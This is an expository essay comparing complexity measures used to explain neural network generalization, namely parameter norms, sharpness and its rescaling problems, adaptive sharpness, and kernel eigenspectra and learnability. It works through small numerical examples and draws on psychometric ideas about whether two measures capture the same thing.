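# Rival measures of complexity in theories of neural network generalization

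## Complexity measures and what would make two of them the same

Researchers develop theories of neural network generalization to explain why a network trained on a finite set of examples also does well on new ones. A neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. To train one to label photographs, a programmer picks a loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability, and an algorithm changes the weights step by step to reduce the average loss. The training loss is the average over the photographs used for training, and the test loss is the average over photographs from the same source that were not used. Researchers also count mislabeled photographs, which gives a training error and a test error. The generalization gap is either the test loss minus the training loss or the test error minus the training error, depending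 on the study. Some papers call this difference the generalization error.

A network that guesses at random has about the same error on the training and test sets, so a small gap between the two errors does not make a network good. A theory of generalization has to explain a small gap together with a low training error. In most theories, the explanation is that the network has found a simple solution. But theories differ in how they measure simplicity, and it is unclear whether the measures quantify one property or several.

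The networks are usually overparameterized, meaning that they have more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the training data equally well, and researchers cannot tell from the training loss alone which of them will do well on new data. These settings can differ in the shape of the loss around them, which the Hessian describes. For a network with *p* weights, the Hessian *H* is the *p*-by-*p* matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. From a minimum of the loss, a small step *v* in the weights raises the loss by about ½*v*ᵀ*Hv*, so large eigenvalues of *H* correspond to steep directions and eigenvalues near zero to flat ones. Because the Hessian is so large (some 2.7 trillion entries for a network with 1.65 million weights), researchers mostly work with summaries such as its trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) or its largest eigenvalue.

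### Why counting weights fails

The obvious measure of a network's complexity is the number of its weights, and classical statistical learning theory gives some reason to use it. The theory ties the generalization gap to the capacity of a whole class of functions, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains for non-specialists. A standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks, capacity is related to the number of weights, but the link between capacity and parameter count is not strict. The curves sin(α*x*) have a single parameter α, yet their VC dimension is infinite, because a curve that oscillates fast enough can match any labelling of suitably placed points.

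The experiment that did most to discredit the count appears in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard networks on the result without changing the settings. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, even though the labels had no connection to the pictures. The table gives the gaps in percentage points of accuracy, calculated from the accuracies in the paper, for networks trained without data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the pictures) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

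| Network | Weights | Gap, true labels | Gap, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, reduced version | 1,649,402 | 14.3 | 90.2 |
| AlexNet, reduced version | 1,387,786 | 23.9 | 90.0 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6 | 89.5 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5 | 88.7 |

The number of weights is a poor predictor of the generalization gap, even on true labels. The Inception network and the three-layer perceptron differ by about 5% in size, but their gaps differ by a factor of three. The count does even worse when true labels are replaced with random ones, because the Inception network's gap rises from 14 points to 90 while its number of weights stays the same. In slides for a 2017 conference talk on the work, Zhang and colleagues put the ratio of weights to training examples at 24 for the smallest perceptron and 179 for a wide residual network, so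 the networks had ample capacity to memorize the data. Networks can fit random labels on larger images too. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

The random labels also make it hard to believe that the training algorithm only ever reaches a small and simple part of what a network can express. If that part were simple, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the training error on random labels would have stayed high. Two more refined quantities also fail to explain generalization. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a class can match random plus-or-minus-one labels. For networks like these it should be close to its maximum of 1, which makes any bound on the gap based on it uninformative. Uniform stability measures how much a training algorithm's output depends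 on any single example. It does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the network that generalizes from the one that doesn't.

Explicit regularization doesn't resolve the problem with the classical account either. The Inception network reached 89.05% test accuracy on true labels with data augmentation and weight decay, and still reached 85.75% without them.

Later work weakened the case for measuring complexity by the number of weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount how Belkin and co-workers in 2019 described "double descent", in which test error first falls as models grow, then rises towards the size at which the model can just fit all the training data, then falls again as the number of weights increases further. The classical theorems remain true, but their conditions do not hold for these networks. As of August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues regard the explanation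 as unfinished.

The random-label experiment is more useful for rejecting complexity measures than for confirming them. A measure passes if it is higher for the network trained on random labels than for the ordinary one, which is a fairly easy test to pass. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) caution in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that random labels change the dataset artificially, so a correlation found this way may not hold among networks that people train in practice.

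### Bounds and measures

A generalization bound is a theorem, usually stating that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the generalization gap is at most ε for every function in a class at once. Here ε depends on the number of examples and on a quantity such as the capacity of the class.

A complexity measure is a number, computed without held-out data, that somebody expects to rise with the generalization gap. The expectation may come from a bound, earlier experiments or intuition, and it may be wrong. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, defines a complexity measure as one that correlates well with generalization. Taken strictly, that definition excludes any measure that turns out to correlate poorly. It seems better to let the term cover all candidates, whether or not they predict generalization well.

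A bound can be correct but uninformative. For linear classifiers with *p* coefficients and *n* examples, the classical bound on the gap between training and test error is of order *p*/*n*. When *p* is larger than *n*, the bound exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate. Specialists call such a bound vacuous, and Jiang and colleagues judged almost all the bounds available in 2019 vacuous on the deep-learning tasks of the time. Some bounds based on compressing the network do better. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under a prior chosen beforehand, so their tightness depends partly on an assumption about the learning problem.

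Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, mention that some bounds grow with the size of the training set while the actual generalization gap shrinks. They propose treating every theory of generalization as a source of predictions, regardless of what proof supports it, and testing those predictions.

### Six candidates

Six measures, or families of measures, have taken the place of the weight count in most of the debate.

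- The parameter norm is the size of the weight vector, usually the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
- Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when someone perturbs the weights.
- The kernel eigenspectrum belongs to kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs through a fixed similarity function, and it is the list of eigenvalues that governs how readily such a method learns each component of a target function.
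- The effective dimension is a count of directions in which each contributes between 0 and 1, according to how strongly the data determine it.
- The learning coefficient is the exponent with which the volume of near-optimal weight settings shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss shrinks.
- The description length is the number of bits (or nats, the same unit with natural logarithms) that it takes to transmit a model, or a model together with the data it encodes, under a stated code.

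The six measures include different kinds of object. The eigenspectrum is a list, so ranking two cases by it requires choosing how to summarize it. Description length depends on a code, and Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that changing the code can make short hypotheses long and long ones short. A claim that two of the six agree is therefore always about particular versions of them in a particular setting.

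### One name for two things, two names for one

Psychologists have argued about this sort of problem for over a century, because they too have many instruments and can't directly observe what those instruments measure. They call it the jingle fallacy to assume that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy to assume that two measures capture different things because their names differ. Rudnev, a researcher who blogs about psychological scales, gives the examples of someone who buys almond milk expecting ordinary milk (jingle) and someone who orders aubergine and is surprised to get eggplant (jangle). Wikipedia traces the first term to Edward Thorndike's *An Introduction to the Theory of Mental and Social Measurements* (1904) and the second to Truman Kelley's *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927), where Kelley complained that people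 treated "achievement" and "intelligence" as distinct despite a large overlap in the evidence.

Jingles occur in widely used tests. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* (2024) discusses two such tests, both labeled "reading comprehension". In two earlier samples of average-to-skilled readers, scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.21 and 0.15.

Both mistakes are easy to make with the six measures. Researchers call a low norm, a smooth function and a short description all "simple", and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the word has been used in place of a missing theorem. They point to classical results that connect the capacity of a *class* of models to the generalization gap, but know of no comparable result for the simplicity of an individual model. Their concern is a jingle, in which one word is used for different things. The six literatures could equally well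 be using different terms for one quantity, which would be a jangle. *Beyond redundancy*, a 2026 article on psychological constructs, observes that researchers give jangles more attention, partly because standard statistical tools detect redundancy fairly easily. The same bias is a risk here, since a high correlation between two measures is easy to publish as a unification.

### Three tests of sameness

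The strictest test of whether two complexity measures, A and B, are the same is whether B is a strictly increasing function of A. If it is, the two rank any collection of networks identically, as Celsius and Fahrenheit rank any collection of days. Their Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones, is then exactly 1. A single pair of networks that A and B order differently is enough to fail the test. An inequality between A and B is not enough to pass it, because two quantities can stay within a factor of two of each other and still rank two similar networks in opposite orders.

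Whether one measure is a function of another can depend on the range of cases considered. Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine, an older linear classifier, as their motivating example. It picks the smallest weight vector *w* for which every training example clears a threshold of 1. Among the solutions it picks, the norm of *w* is exactly one divided by the margin, the distance from the dividing plane to the nearest training example, so norm and margin carry the same information. Doubling *w* by hand doubles the norm but leaves the plane where it was, so the margin and every prediction stay the same.

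An invariance test asks whether two measures stay fixed under the same irrelevant changes. A change is irrelevant if it leaves the network's function alone, because the test error and the generalization gap then stay the same. Many networks have a rescaling symmetry, which means that multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number does not affect the function. If measure A stays fixed under such a change and measure B does not, B cannot be a function of A over all weight settings. Two measures that share an invariance may still be unrelated. A measure that varies under an irrelevant change can also still predict well in practice. Dziugaite and colleagues give a valid bound on a support vector machine's error that uses the norm of the learned weights, although the error itself does not depend on the norm. The bound holds for the weights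 that training produces but breaks if someone alters the norm afterwards.

When no proof is available, two measures can be compared empirically by changing something on purpose and checking whether they move together. Correlation across many trained networks is not enough. Jiang and colleagues note that changing the batch size, the number of examples the algorithm uses per step, may lower both a measure and the generalization gap even if the measure plays no part in lowering the gap. The same problem arises when comparing two measures with each other. A better design varies one setting at a time, holds the rest fixed, and examines each kind of change separately. Dziugaite and colleagues add that an average over settings can hide a complete failure in one of them, and they judge a theory by its worst case.

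Psychology has a more developed account of what such evidence can establish. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) require a measure to have both convergent and discriminant validity. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with an independent way of measuring the same thing, as when a bathroom scale agrees with the balance at the doctor's. It has discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of something else. If the readings of a device sold as a body-fat meter rise and fall exactly with those of a bathroom scale, the device is probably just measuring weight. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and with the matching subtests of a general mental alertness test at 0.31 to 0.48,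 which left little reason to think that social intelligence was distinct from general mental alertness.

They also warn that two scores may agree because they were obtained in the same way. In one of their examples, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their courtesy ratings correlated at 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. Most of the agreement between the two ratings came from the rating method. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*, recommends stating in advance which outside quantities should correlate equally with two measures suspected of being the same, and which should not.

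This applies to networks by close analogy. Two measures computed from the same Hessian share a method, and so do two sums over all the weights. If two measures both grow with the number of weights, they will agree across networks of different widths even if they have nothing else in common, so their agreement means little until someone repeats the comparison at a fixed width.

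## Parameter norms and sharpness

Rescaling the layers of a network can change both the norm ‖*w*‖ of its weight vector *w* and the sharpness of the loss around *w*, even when the network still computes the same function. Researchers have proposed several fixes, each of which solves part of the problem.

### Norms, and why a small one might help

Some researchers prefer the distance from initialization, ‖*w* − *w*₀‖, which is how far training has moved the weights from their starting values *w*₀, which are usually random. Other norms take account of the layers, using the matrix of weights *W*ᵢ between each neighbouring pair. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, so the product of the spectral norms limits how far apart a network can push two nearby inputs. To calculate the path norm, one multiplies the weights along each path from an input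 to an output, squares each product, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Both quantities change quickly with depth, so Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, take a root of each that matches the number of layers before they compare networks. Another objection to the path norm, made in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* (2018), is that it counts every path separately although the paths depend on one another.

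Linear predictors show why a small norm might help. If the output is *w*·*x*, moving the input by a distance *d* changes the output by at most ‖*w*‖*d*. A predictor with a small norm therefore cannot give very different outputs for similar inputs, which it would often need to do to fit random labels. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) recall in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that limiting the norm controls the capacity of linear predictors, whatever the number of weights. The same reasoning applies to neural networks. The functions a network can express may be able to fit anything, but if training ends at a low norm, only the capacity of the low-norm functions matters.

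The bounds for neural networks are much looser than those for linear predictors. One is proportional to the product of 4‖*W*ᵢ‖²_F over the layers, where the Frobenius norm ‖*W*‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In a ten-layer network, the factors of 4 alone multiply to about a million. Such a bound is more useful for comparing networks of the same depth than as a guarantee. Smoothness, in the sense of a limit on how fast the output can change with the input, does not fully explain generalization either, because by itself it gives a capacity bound that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

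Norms also need a correction for the size of the outputs. A classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower this loss further by scaling up all its logits, and the loss approaches zero only as the logits go to infinity. The norm of the weights then mostly reflects when training stopped. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore divide norms by the margin, which for one example is the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the other logits. For a whole training set, they use the margin that 5% of the examples fall below, since the smallest margin depends too much on a few unusual examples. With this correction, all four norms they tried were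 higher for networks trained on random labels than for networks trained on true ones.

### Definitions of sharpness

The intuition behind sharpness is that small errors in the weights barely raise the loss of a solution in a wide valley, so its weights take fewer bits to specify and its loss should stay low under the small shift from training loss to test loss. Researchers define sharpness in several ways. Average-case sharpness is the expected rise in training loss after adding independent normal noise of standard deviation ρ to every weight. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise within a distance ρ of the solution.

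At a minimum of the loss, and for small ρ, the average-case rise is about ½ρ² times the trace of the Hessian, and the worst-case rise is about ½ρ² times its top eigenvalue. The trace and the top eigenvalue can rank two minima differently. A minimum with one eigenvalue of 10 and the rest zero has a smaller trace than a minimum with twenty eigenvalues of 1, but a larger top eigenvalue. In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) instead measure how unevenly the total curvature is spread over the eigenvalues of a single layer's Hessian. The minimum with twenty equal eigenvalues is flatter on their measure, whatever the size of those eigenvalues.

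Average-case and worst-case sharpness differ more away from a minimum. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that the slope of the loss cancels out of the average but dominates the worst case, so worst-case sharpness at a small radius measures the gradient when training has stopped early. This matters for large image classifiers, which people often don't train to zero training error. At a larger radius ρ, the quadratic approximation fails, and the Hessian no longer determines sharpness.

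Sharpness alone does not bound the generalization gap. For the smaller networks that Neyshabur and colleagues trained, worst-case sharpness was even lower after training on random labels than after training on true ones. They join it to the norm through PAC-Bayes theory, a family of bounds for predictors with random noise in their weights. Suppose that someone trains a network on *n* examples and adds normal noise of standard deviation ρ to each weight. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the expected test loss of the noisy network is at most

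training loss + average-case sharpness at ρ + 4√[(‖*w*‖²/2ρ² + ln(2*n*/δ))/*n*].

The norm comes from the distance between the noisy weights and a "prior", a distribution that must not depend on the training data and that here is centred at zero. If the prior is centred at the starting weights instead, ‖*w* − *w*₀‖ replaces ‖*w*‖, which is one reason for measuring distance from initialization. A larger ρ shrinks the norm term but typically raises the sharpness term, and neither term can replace the other in this bound.

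### A loss with two weights

The effect of rescaling is easiest to see in a network with one input *x*, one hidden unit and one output, which computes *w*₁*w*₂*x*. With squared error and a single training example whose input and target are both 1, the loss is (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)². It is zero wherever *w*₁*w*₂ = 1, so the minima form a curve that includes (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). At both points the network returns its input unchanged, so its error on any new data is the same.

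The squared norm is 1 + 1 = 2 at (1, 1) and 100 + 0.01 = 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The second derivative of the loss is 2*w*₂² with respect to *w*₁ and 2*w*₁² with respect to *w*₂, and the mixed derivative is 4*w*₁*w*₂ − 2, which equals 2 on the curve of minima. The trace of the Hessian is 2(*w*₁² + *w*₂²), or 4 at the first point and 200.02 at the second. The determinant is zero on the curve, so the eigenvalue for the direction along the curve is zero and the other equals the trace.

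Measuring sharpness over a finite radius doesn't help. Under noise of standard deviation ρ, the loss rises on average by exactly ρ²(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) + ρ⁴. The worst-case loss also depends on the weights. The points within distance ρ = 0.1 of (10, 0.1) include (10, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 1, while the loss within 0.1 of (1, 1) never exceeds 0.022.

The path norm and the adaptive trace do stay the same. The network has a single path, so its path norm is |*w*₁*w*₂| = 1. The adaptive trace multiplies each curvature by the square of its weight before adding, which gives *w*₁²·2*w*₂² + *w*₂²·2*w*₁² = 4(*w*₁*w*₂)² = 4.

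| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared parameter norm | 2 | 100.01 |
| Hessian trace | 4 | 200.02 |
| Top eigenvalue | 4 | 200.02 |
| Average rise in loss at ρ = 0.1 | 0.0201 | 1.0002 |
| Path norm | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptive trace | 4 | 4 |

On the curve of minima, the Hessian trace is always twice the squared norm. The two measures therefore rank these solutions identically, which meets the strictest test for being the same measure, although both depend on more than the function the network computes. Andriushchenko and colleagues study somewhat larger models called diagonal linear networks, which are linear predictors whose coefficients β*ᵢ* are products *uᵢvᵢ* of two weights. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the Hessian trace at a zero-loss minimum is again proportional to the squared parameter norm.

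### Rescaling symmetry in larger networks

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the same thing happens in networks of practical interest. Most of its results concern ReLU networks, whose hidden units output max(*z*, 0). These networks have the rescaling symmetry because max(α*z*, 0) = α·max(*z*, 0) for any positive α. Multiplying a hidden layer's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α lowers the curvatures along the incoming weights by a factor of α² and raises those along the outgoing weights by the same factor.

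It follows that for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, there is another minimum that computes the same function and has an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. The trace can also be made arbitrarily large, since at a minimum it is at least as large as the top eigenvalue. In a deep network, Dinh and colleagues can raise nearly all the non-zero eigenvalues at once, leaving out at most as many as there are weights in the smallest layer, so the sharpness need not be confined to a few steep directions in a wide valley. For worst-case sharpness at a finite radius, they shrink one layer until the neighbourhood includes the network in which that layer is zero, just as the neighbourhood of (10, 0.1) includes (10, 0). That network gives the same output for every input, so its loss is at least that of the best constant prediction.

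An older definition of flatness fails in the opposite way. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who proposed searching for flat minima in the 1990s, defined flatness as the size of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays nearly constant. In a ReLU network with a hidden layer, this region has infinite volume around every minimum (leaving aside networks with a layer of zeros), so the definition cannot rank minima. In the two-weight example, the strip around the curve of minima narrows as it runs outward, but its total area is still infinite.

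These results show that raw sharpness is not a property of the function a network computes. They also refute the general claim that sharp minima generalize badly, because every minimum that generalizes well has a sharp counterpart that generalizes equally well. But Dinh and colleagues construct these counterparts by hand, and ordinary training may never reach them. Sharpness could still distinguish solutions that generalize well from those that don't among the ones training reaches. The norm of a support vector machine is similarly informative, even though doubling the weights changes the norm without changing the classifications. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among minima found by standard algorithms, those that generalized well had tended to be flatter.

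*Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) points out that rescaling two layers can make a flat minimum sharp but cannot make every sharp minimum flat, because it does not change the ratio between two curvatures in the same layer. In the two-weight example, the trace has no upper limit along the curve but never falls below 4. One could therefore compare networks by the lowest sharpness that rescaling can achieve. Neyshabur and colleagues describe the path norm similarly, as the minimum of a product of layer norms over all rescalings of individual hidden units.

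This defence works only for a fixed way of writing down the weights. Dinh and colleagues also consider weight normalization, a common technique in which a unit's weights are *s*·*v*/‖*v*‖ and training adjusts the number *s* and the vector *v*. Making *v* longer leaves the function unchanged but flattens the loss with respect to *v* without limit, although it also affects training by changing the effective learning rate. More generally, a suitable change of coordinates can make almost any minimum look flatter or sharper than another. Dinh and colleagues conclude that a claim about flatness has no meaning until its author specifies the parametrization.

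### Adaptive sharpness

The most widely used fix measures perturbations relative to the size of the weights. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines adaptive sharpness as the largest rise in loss over all perturbations *v* for which √(Σ(*vᵢ*/*wᵢ*)²) is at most ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a single weight can move by up to 10% of its own size if the other weights don't change.

To see why rescaling has no effect, suppose we multiply each weight *wᵢ* by a positive number *aᵢ*, chosen so that the rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged whatever the weights are. Changing *wᵢ* by 10% before the rescaling then gives the same function as changing *aᵢwᵢ* by 10% after it. The allowed perturbations therefore reach the same functions before and after, so the largest rise in loss is the same. The average-case version is invariant for the same reason. In the two-weight example it equals 2ρ² + ρ⁴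 at every minimum, and for small ρ it is about ρ²/2 times the adaptive trace.

In practice the invariance is sometimes only approximate. An earlier measure by Keskar and colleagues let each weight move by up to ε(|*wᵢ*| + 1) for a small ε. Kwon and colleagues call it a special case of adaptive sharpness, while Andriushchenko and colleagues say it only reduces the problem. The added 1 supports Andriushchenko and colleagues' view, because it lets a weight of 0.1 move by 1.1ε, whereas a strictly proportional limit would be 0.1ε. Kwon and colleagues also add a constant to each |*wᵢ*| for numerical stability, but it is much smaller and so has a similar but smaller effect.

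Some other repairs work when whole layers are rescaled but fail when a single hidden unit is. Take a network with one input, two hidden units, one output and all four weights equal to 1. The spectral norm of each layer is √2, and their product is 2. If the weight into the first unit becomes 10 and the weight out of it becomes 0.1, the function stays the same, but the product of spectral norms rises to 10.1. The path norm stays at √2. In *Normalized Flat Minima*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019) showed that such a change can make the spectral and Frobenius norms of both layers arbitrarily large, which undermines generalization bounds that rely on these norms. Cheng and colleagues list the product of spectral norms as scale-invariant, which is correct only for the rescaling of whole layers.

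Tsuzuku and colleagues also traced the problem with sharpness to the PAC-Bayes bound, in which every weight receives noise of the same size. They gave each layer its own noise level and chose the levels that minimize the bound. The resulting measure combines norm and sharpness in the sum over layers of √(‖*W*ᵢ‖²_F·*Tᵢ*), where ‖*W*ᵢ‖²_F is the layer's squared norm and *Tᵢ* is its share of the Hessian trace. Rescaling whole layers multiplies one factor and divides the other by the same amount, so the measure doesn't change. In the two-weight example, it is 2√2 at every minimum. To cover rescaling of single hidden units as well, they gave each row and column of a weight matrix its own noise scale.

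*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls the general problem unsolved because rescaling single neurons can still change flatness measures. That is true of the layer-wise repairs, but the proof for adaptive sharpness allows a different factor for every weight, so it covers single neurons too. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked that the proof also covers the main rescalings in residual networks and vision transformers. In transformers it holds only approximately at the one point where the GELU activation function replaces ReLU.

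Several invariant measures share the name "adaptive sharpness", and which of them is relevant depends on the data. In diagonal linear networks, average-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients βᵢ², while the worst-case version depends only on the largest of them. A different invariant scaling of the perturbations changes the average case to the sum of the absolute values |βᵢ|. That sum is a good guide to generalization when most of the true coefficients are zero, but the largest coefficient is a better guide when the true coefficients are all of similar size.

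### Scaling the logits

Even adaptive sharpness has a defect when the loss is cross-entropy. Multiplying all the logits by a number greater than 1 leaves every predicted class unchanged, but if the training error is already zero, it pushes the training loss towards zero, where the surface is flat.

A classifier with one weight *w* shows how large the effect is. For a single training example with input 1 and a positive label, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−*w*)). Raising *w*, and therefore the norm, from 2 to 10 changes no prediction on any input, but the curvature falls from 0.105 to 0.000045. The adaptive version, which multiplies the curvature by *w*², also falls, from 0.42 to 0.0045. Norm and raw sharpness move in opposite directions here but rose together in the two-weight example, so neither can be an increasing function of the other across all networks.

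Sensitivity to the scale of the logits is a defect in a measure meant to predict the generalization gap in error, but not necessarily in one meant to predict the gap in loss. Scaling the logits doesn't change the test error, but it does change the test loss, because more confident mistakes incur a higher loss.

Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed logit normalisation as a fix, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used it in some of their experiments. It divides the logits for each input by their standard deviation across the classes before the loss is calculated. Multiplying the output layer by a positive number then has no effect on the loss. It can still change raw sharpness, because the same absolute step is a smaller relative change to larger weights, so the fix works only with an adaptive measure. With only two classes, normalisation removes too much information, because the normalised logits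 always differ by exactly 2 and the loss changes only when a prediction flips.

Cheng and colleagues measure the network's outputs instead of its weights. Their function norm is the overall size of the logits on a fixed set of inputs after subtracting each input's average logit. It does not depend on the parametrization, but it grows in direct proportion to the logits.

The table shows which measures stay fixed under each change, taking the loss to be cross-entropy.

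| Measure | Rescaling whole layers | Rescaling one hidden unit | Scaling the logits through the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | No | No | No |
| Distance from initialization | No | No | No |
| Product of spectral norms | Yes | No | Only after division by the margin |
| Path norm | Yes | Yes | Only after division by the margin |
| Function norm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hessian trace, top eigenvalue, or rise in loss at a fixed radius | No | No | No |
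| Layer norms multiplied by layer curvatures | Yes | No | Only with logit normalisation |
| Rényi sharpness of a single layer | Yes | No | Only with logit normalisation |
| Adaptive sharpness, weight by weight | Yes | Yes | Only with logit normalisation |

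## Kernel eigenspectra and effective dimension

Norms and sharpness start from a network's weights, whereas kernel eigenspectra come from an older method, kernel regression. Theorists have an approximate formula for the test error of kernel regression, and it contains a sum over the kernel's eigenvalues. Many researchers call this sum the effective dimension, but they also use that name, or a close variant, for several other counts. Errors in this section are mean squared errors unless stated otherwise, so the generalization gap is a difference in loss.

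### Kernel regression and its eigenvalues

Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input *x* as a weighted sum of its similarities *K*(*x*, *x*′) to the *n* training inputs *x*′, where the kernel *K* is a fixed similarity function. Kernel *ridge* regression chooses the weights that minimize the squared training errors plus δ times the squared norm of the predicted function. The kernel defines this norm, and δ is called the ridge. With δ = 0, the method picks the function with the smallest norm among those that fit the training data exactly.

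If we multiply a function of *x*′ by the kernel *K*(*x*, *x*′) and average over inputs *x*′ from the data distribution, we get a new function of *x*. This usually changes the function's shape, but an eigenfunction φ*ᵢ* is only multiplied by a number, its eigenvalue η*ᵢ*. The eigenvalues therefore depend on the data distribution as well as on the kernel. The target, the function that generates the labels, is a sum of eigenfunctions (also called modes) with coefficients *vᵢ*.

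A neural network behaves like a kernel method when training barely changes its *neural tangent kernel*. This happens when the layers are wide enough and the random starting weights are scaled suitably. For any two inputs, the kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, one taken at each input.

Networks that compute the same function can have different tangent kernels. For the network *w*₁*w*₂*x* from the previous section, the kernel is (*w*₁² + *w*₂²)*xx*′. If *x*² averages 1, its only non-zero eigenvalue is the squared parameter norm, which rescaling changes. This rescaling only multiplies the kernel by a constant, which changes no prediction when there is no ridge. In a larger network, though, rescaling one hidden unit changes the kernel's shape as well as its scale.

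### Learnability

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, describe kernel regression as a competition between modes. To find the learnability of mode *i*, one trains on labels from φ*ᵢ* itself and averages the product of φ*ᵢ* and the learned function over inputs and training sets. It is 0 if the method has learned nothing of the mode and 1 if it has learned all of it. Their estimate is

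*Lᵢ* = η*ᵢ*/(η*ᵢ* + κ),

where κ is the same for every mode and solves

*n* = Σ*Lᵢ* + δ/κ.

A mode with η*ᵢ* = κ is half learned. More data lowers κ, so modes with smaller eigenvalues take more data to learn. By the second equation, the learnabilities sum to *n* minus the ridge term δ/κ. Simon and colleagues prove that, for any training set and any complete set of orthogonal functions of unit size, the sum is exactly *n* without a ridge and less than *n* with one. No kernel can therefore learn every function well, since raising one eigenvalue can only lower the learnability of the other modes.

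The predicted test error is

*E* = *E*₀·[Σ(1 − *Lᵢ*)²*vᵢ*² + σ²], with *E*₀ = *n*/(*n* − Σ*Lᵢ*²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, including the test labels. The factor *E*₀ is always above 1 and measures how much the method overfits noise. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, had obtained an equivalent formula with methods from statistical physics. Their κ is *n* times as large, and they leave the noise out of the test labels.

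Neither derivation is a full proof. Simon and colleagues assume, for example, that replacing the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones doesn't change the errors. But the predictions fit experiments well for kernel regression on photographs and for trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. In one experiment, the agreement was still good when the layers had only 20 units.

### The same spectrum with different targets

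Suppose a kernel has three non-zero eigenvalues, 9, 1 and 1/9, and we train on ten noiseless examples with a ridge of δ = 8.5. Then κ = 1, because this value gives learnabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and their sum plus δ/κ is 1.5 + 8.5 = 10, the number of examples. The squared learnabilities sum to 1.07, so *E*₀ = 10/8.93, or about 1.12. The table gives the predicted errors when the target is a single mode with coefficient 1. In Simon and colleagues' formula, the training error is the test error multiplied by δ²/(*n*κ)², a factor of 0.7225 here.

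| Target | Eigenvalue | Learnability | Test error | Training error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mode | 9 | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Second mode | 1 | 0.5 | 0.280 | 0.202 | 0.078 |
| Third mode | 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.907 | 0.655 | 0.252 |

The gap for the third mode is 81 times the gap for the first, even though the kernel, the ridge and the number of examples are the same in every row. No summary of the eigenvalues alone can predict this difference, because it also depends on how much of the target lies in the modes with large eigenvalues.

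Canatar and colleagues call this second quantity task-model alignment and measure it with the cumulative power *C*(*k*), the share of the target's total squared coefficients in the first *k* modes. If two targets share a data distribution and one has a higher *C*(*k*) for every *k*, that target has lower error, relative to its own size, at every sample size. If the curves cross, there is no such fixed order of errors.

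The same thing happens with real images. Canatar and colleagues applied the tangent kernel of a two-layer network to handwritten digits. The eigenvalues were very similar for telling 0s from 1s and for telling 8s from 9s, but the error fell faster on the first task, where the cumulative power *C*(*k*) also rose faster. They found a similar pattern with another kernel on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, where the eigenvalues were similar but the cumulative powers were very different.

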